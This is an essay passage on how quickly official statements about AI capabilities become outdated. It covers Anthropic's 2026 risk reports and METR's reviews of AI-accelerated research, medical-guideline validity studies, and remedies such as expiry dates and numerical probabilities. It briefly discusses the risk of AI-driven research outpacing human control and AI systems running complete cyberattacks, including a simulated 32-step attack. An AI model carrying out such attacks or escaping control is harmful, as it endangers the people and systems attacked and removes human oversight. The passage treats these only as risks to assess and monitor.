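AI developers publish statements too, and governments rely on them because nobody else can see inside the companies. Anthropic published two reports in 2026 on the risks from its models. One of those risks is automated research, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI until people can't keep it under control.

The August edition covered February to July. Anthropic still rated that risk "low", but with less confidence than before, partly because the models had reached the top of its best tests, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company put into use.

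Anthropic told the public that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, which read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording is true of 1.97, but it is also true of 1.2, and a reader who guessed 1.2 would have badly underestimated the pace. It therefore understated the acceleration without being false. Ministers did something similar when they quoted the reassuring half of Southwood's opinion on beef.

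In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times.

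METR's "twice" and Anthropic's "factor of 2" use different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with what it could do without AI, while METR compared the models' progress with an earlier period, so METR's figure also includes the effects of other causes, such as more computing power. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but left out the limit to well-specified tasks.

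Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said publishing it could help other developers go faster. That is a real danger, but the redaction means the public has to trust METR's judgement on a question where the company's own wording had been incomplete.

Outside review can improve a company's statements. METR (2026) reviewed the February report and expected Anthropic to change the public text in line with its review. METR published both the original and an updated version of that review, with a list of the differences.

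### Thresholds for observed and expected ability

Five days after METR's findings, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The company's policy allows either basis, and conclusions drawn from each go out of date in different ways.

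Suppose a company sets a threshold at the point where AI makes its research twice as fast. In July it measures a factor of 1.8, which then grows by 5% a month. When the company publishes in October, it truthfully reports that it hadn't reached the threshold in July, but the factor is now about 2.1. A threshold for observed ability will often be triggered late because models keep improving while the company measures and writes.

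If the threshold instead applied once the company expected to reach 2 within six months, the company would have met it by April, when the factor was still below 1.6, and would have had half a year to prepare. But if progress had then stalled at 1.8, the company would have raised a false alarm and had to decide whether to withdraw the announcement.

A dated statement about observed ability stays true, but a forecast of ability can turn out to be wrong, so it needs a deadline that tells readers when to check it. Without one, a company can say for years that it expects to reach a capability threshold "soon".

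People who make forecasts may also have reasons to favour a particular answer. A company about to sell shares could benefit from telling investors to expect rapid progress, though it could face lawsuits for misleading them. Predicting slow progress could benefit a company that wants to avoid new safety duties. Measurements are harder to skew, but only if they are precise enough. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 has 2 near the middle, so it couldn't have shown whether Anthropic had passed a threshold of 2 on METR's measure.

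### How long medical advice stays valid

Nobody has measured how long official statements about AI stay accurate, but doctors have studied the same problem in their own guidelines. Paul Shekelle and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality Clinical Practice Guidelines*, assessed 17 US government-sponsored guidelines by asking members of the original panels what had changed and searching for new research. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the evidence on the last was unclear. Shekelle and colleagues estimated that a tenth of such guidelines would be outdated after 3.6 years and half after 5.8, and recommended checking them every three years.

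In *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (2007), Kaveh Shojania and colleagues studied 100 reviews that pooled the results of medical trials. They looked for signs that a review needed updating, such as new trials that changed the size of an effect by at least half or revealed a serious harm. The median time before a sign appeared was 5.5 years, but 23% of the reviews showed one within two years, and 7% already had one on the day they were published.

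Laura Martínez García and colleagues (2014) tracked individual recommendations instead of whole documents in *The validity of recommendations from clinical guidelines*. They took 113 recommendations from four Spanish guidelines, searched for new evidence and asked clinical experts whether it changed the advice. About 92% of the recommendations were still valid after one year and 78% after four. If they kept going out of date at a steady rate, half would still be valid after about 11 years.

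Single recommendations last longer than whole documents because a document is out of date as soon as one important part of it is. If a guideline has ten recommendations and each has a 90% chance of still being right, the chance that all ten are right is 35%, assuming they fail independently. Replacing one outdated recommendation takes much less work than reissuing the whole guideline.

### The same calculation for AI

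A half-life is the time it takes for half of a set of statements to become outdated. If statements become outdated at a steady rate, the share still current is one half raised to the power of their age divided by the half-life. With Shojania's half-life of 5.5 years, 78% of statements would still be current after two years, close to the 77% of reviews in the study that showed no sign of needing an update by then.

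The nine-month half-life for statements about AI is an assumption, chosen to illustrate what a much shorter half-life would mean. The true figure could be quite different, and it surely varies between general statements, such as "chatbots make mistakes", and specific ones, such as "the best model scores 45%".

| Age of the statement | Still standing, half-life 5.5 years | Still standing, half-life 9 months (assumed) |
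|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 88% | 40% |
| 18 months | 83% | 25% |
| 2 years | 78% | 16% |
| 3 years | 69% | 6% |

By August 2026, the civil service playbook had gone more than 18 months without a listed update. That would be normal for a medical guideline, but if claims about AI become outdated at the assumed rate, three-quarters of the playbook's claims about what current systems can do would no longer be true.

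An institution that wants at least 90% of its statements to be right at each review would need to review them every ten months if they have the longer half-life, and about every six weeks if they have the shorter one. Few government departments could review statements every six weeks, so they would do better to make fewer statements that go out of date so fast.

The steady rate is only a rough model. At a steady rate with a half-life of 5.8 years, a tenth of Shekelle's medical guidelines would have been outdated in less than a year, but it actually took 3.6 years. The guidelines held up well at first and then became outdated faster. Claims about AI might instead fail in clusters, because a single new model can overturn many of them in a week.

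### Six ways to keep guidance current

Each of these remedies has a cost, and few of them have had a proper test.

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name the system, version and date | Longer sentences that readers may not know how to apply | Makes claims checkable, but reporters often drop the details |
| Set an expiry date | Someone has to renew the text, or readers lose it | Medical studies suggest how long to allow |
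| List events that trigger a review | Someone has to watch for them, and the list may miss the important one | Little direct evidence |
| Give probabilities | Readers misjudge probability words | Experiments show that adding numbers helps |
| Keep a "living" guideline | Permanent staff and frequent changes | Worked in the pandemic, with little evidence on results for patients |
| Write rules that need no capability claim | May stay too strict, and don't help people choose tasks | Basic security advice survived every NCSC forecast |

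The easiest remedy is to name the system. AISI, for example, estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks are similar to those in AISI's tests. A newspaper couldn't easily turn that into "AI can hack". But a model's name isn't always enough, because it can stay the same when the model changes. A newer version of Mythos Preview, with the same name, finished the 32-step simulated attack in six attempts out of ten, up from three.

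The NCSC's time horizons are a mild form of expiry date. The agency replaced its 2024 assessment after about 15 months, before its two-year horizon ended. A stricter approach is to remove old advice automatically. Until it closed in 2018 when its funding ended, the US government's National Guideline Clearinghouse, an online library for doctors, removed guidelines that nobody had reviewed within five years. An expiry date can leave people with no advice to follow, as American parents found with peanuts in 2008.

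Review triggers work only if someone can tell when the triggering event has happened. In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" and promised to keep that assumption under review. Its example of transformative AI was a hypothetical system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. Models that write out their reasoning arrived later that year, and AISI measures its faster trend in cyber ability from then, but these models were nowhere near that example. A better trigger would have been "when an AI system completes one of AISI's simulated attacks". That would have prompted a review in spring 2026, about half a year before the new assessment came out.

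Probabilities are the right tool for forecasts, and they make it possible to grade an institution later, but they need to be given in numbers as well as words. David Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested the terms that the UN's climate panel uses, such as "very likely", on people in 24 countries. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, but they interpreted them more accurately when numbers appeared next to the words. The NCSC puts its probability scale near the start of each assessment, but most people who read "unlikely" in a news story will never see it.

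A living guideline has a team that keeps searching for new evidence and changes a recommendation as soon as the evidence justifies it. The World Health Organization kept one for COVID-19 drugs. In November 2020 it advised against giving the antiviral remdesivir to hospital patients, and in 2022, after more trials, it recommended the drug for certain groups. Australia's COVID-19 taskforce initially updated its treatment guidelines every week, but lost its funding in 2023. These teams showed that an institution can keep up with fast-moving research, but there is much less evidence that this helped patients more than careful updates every few months would have. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a cheaper method, publishing Key Updates between editions.

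Constant revision also uses up readers' time. Suppose 500,000 civil servants each spent five minutes on every new version of a guideline. Monthly updates would take 500,000 hours a year, about the annual working hours of 300 full-time staff. In practice, most people would stop reading, and some would follow an old version without knowing it. A department could avoid much of this by changing its rules rarely and keeping test results on a separate page that it updates often. Only people choosing a tool would need to read that page.

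Rules that don't depend on what AI can do last longest. "Install security updates promptly" was good advice in January 2024 and even better advice in November 2026. But adding a deadline can make a rule depend on an unstated assumption about what AI can do. Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate, has required firms to install critical updates within 14 days. By May 2025 the NCSC was warning that attackers were exploiting newly disclosed weaknesses within days and that AI would almost certainly shorten the time further. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days of the release of two updates in October 2026, although most didn't work. A 14-day limit is reasonable only if attackers usually need longer than that, so someone has to review it as AI improves.

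In a guide for all staff, such as the playbook, the best fix is usually to delete the claim about what AI can do and keep the rule. A forecasting agency cannot do this, because people come to it for the forecast. It should include a dated result, a numerical probability and a review date, which add only a few lines.

### A model sentence

The NCSC's statement that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop" is a good one to rewrite, because it had no date of its own, no probability and no test. In December 2026 the agency could have replaced it with this:

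> In November 2026, Google reported a cyber attack that AI had run from start to finish. The AI-assisted attacks we have seen so far used only known weaknesses. We think it is likely (55% to 75%) that AI will run a complete attack using a previously unknown weakness by 31 December 2027. We will review this forecast on 1 March 2027, or within two weeks of a confirmed case. Either way, we recommend installing security updates as soon as they are available.

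The probability is a placeholder, since only the NCSC has the secret intelligence to choose a good one. The rewrite replaces "advanced" with something an investigator could check, and "to 2027" with an exact end date. The first two sentences will still be true in 2030 as a record of what the agency knew. The forecast may be wrong, but readers will know when to look again. Those who read only the last sentence will still get the most useful advice.
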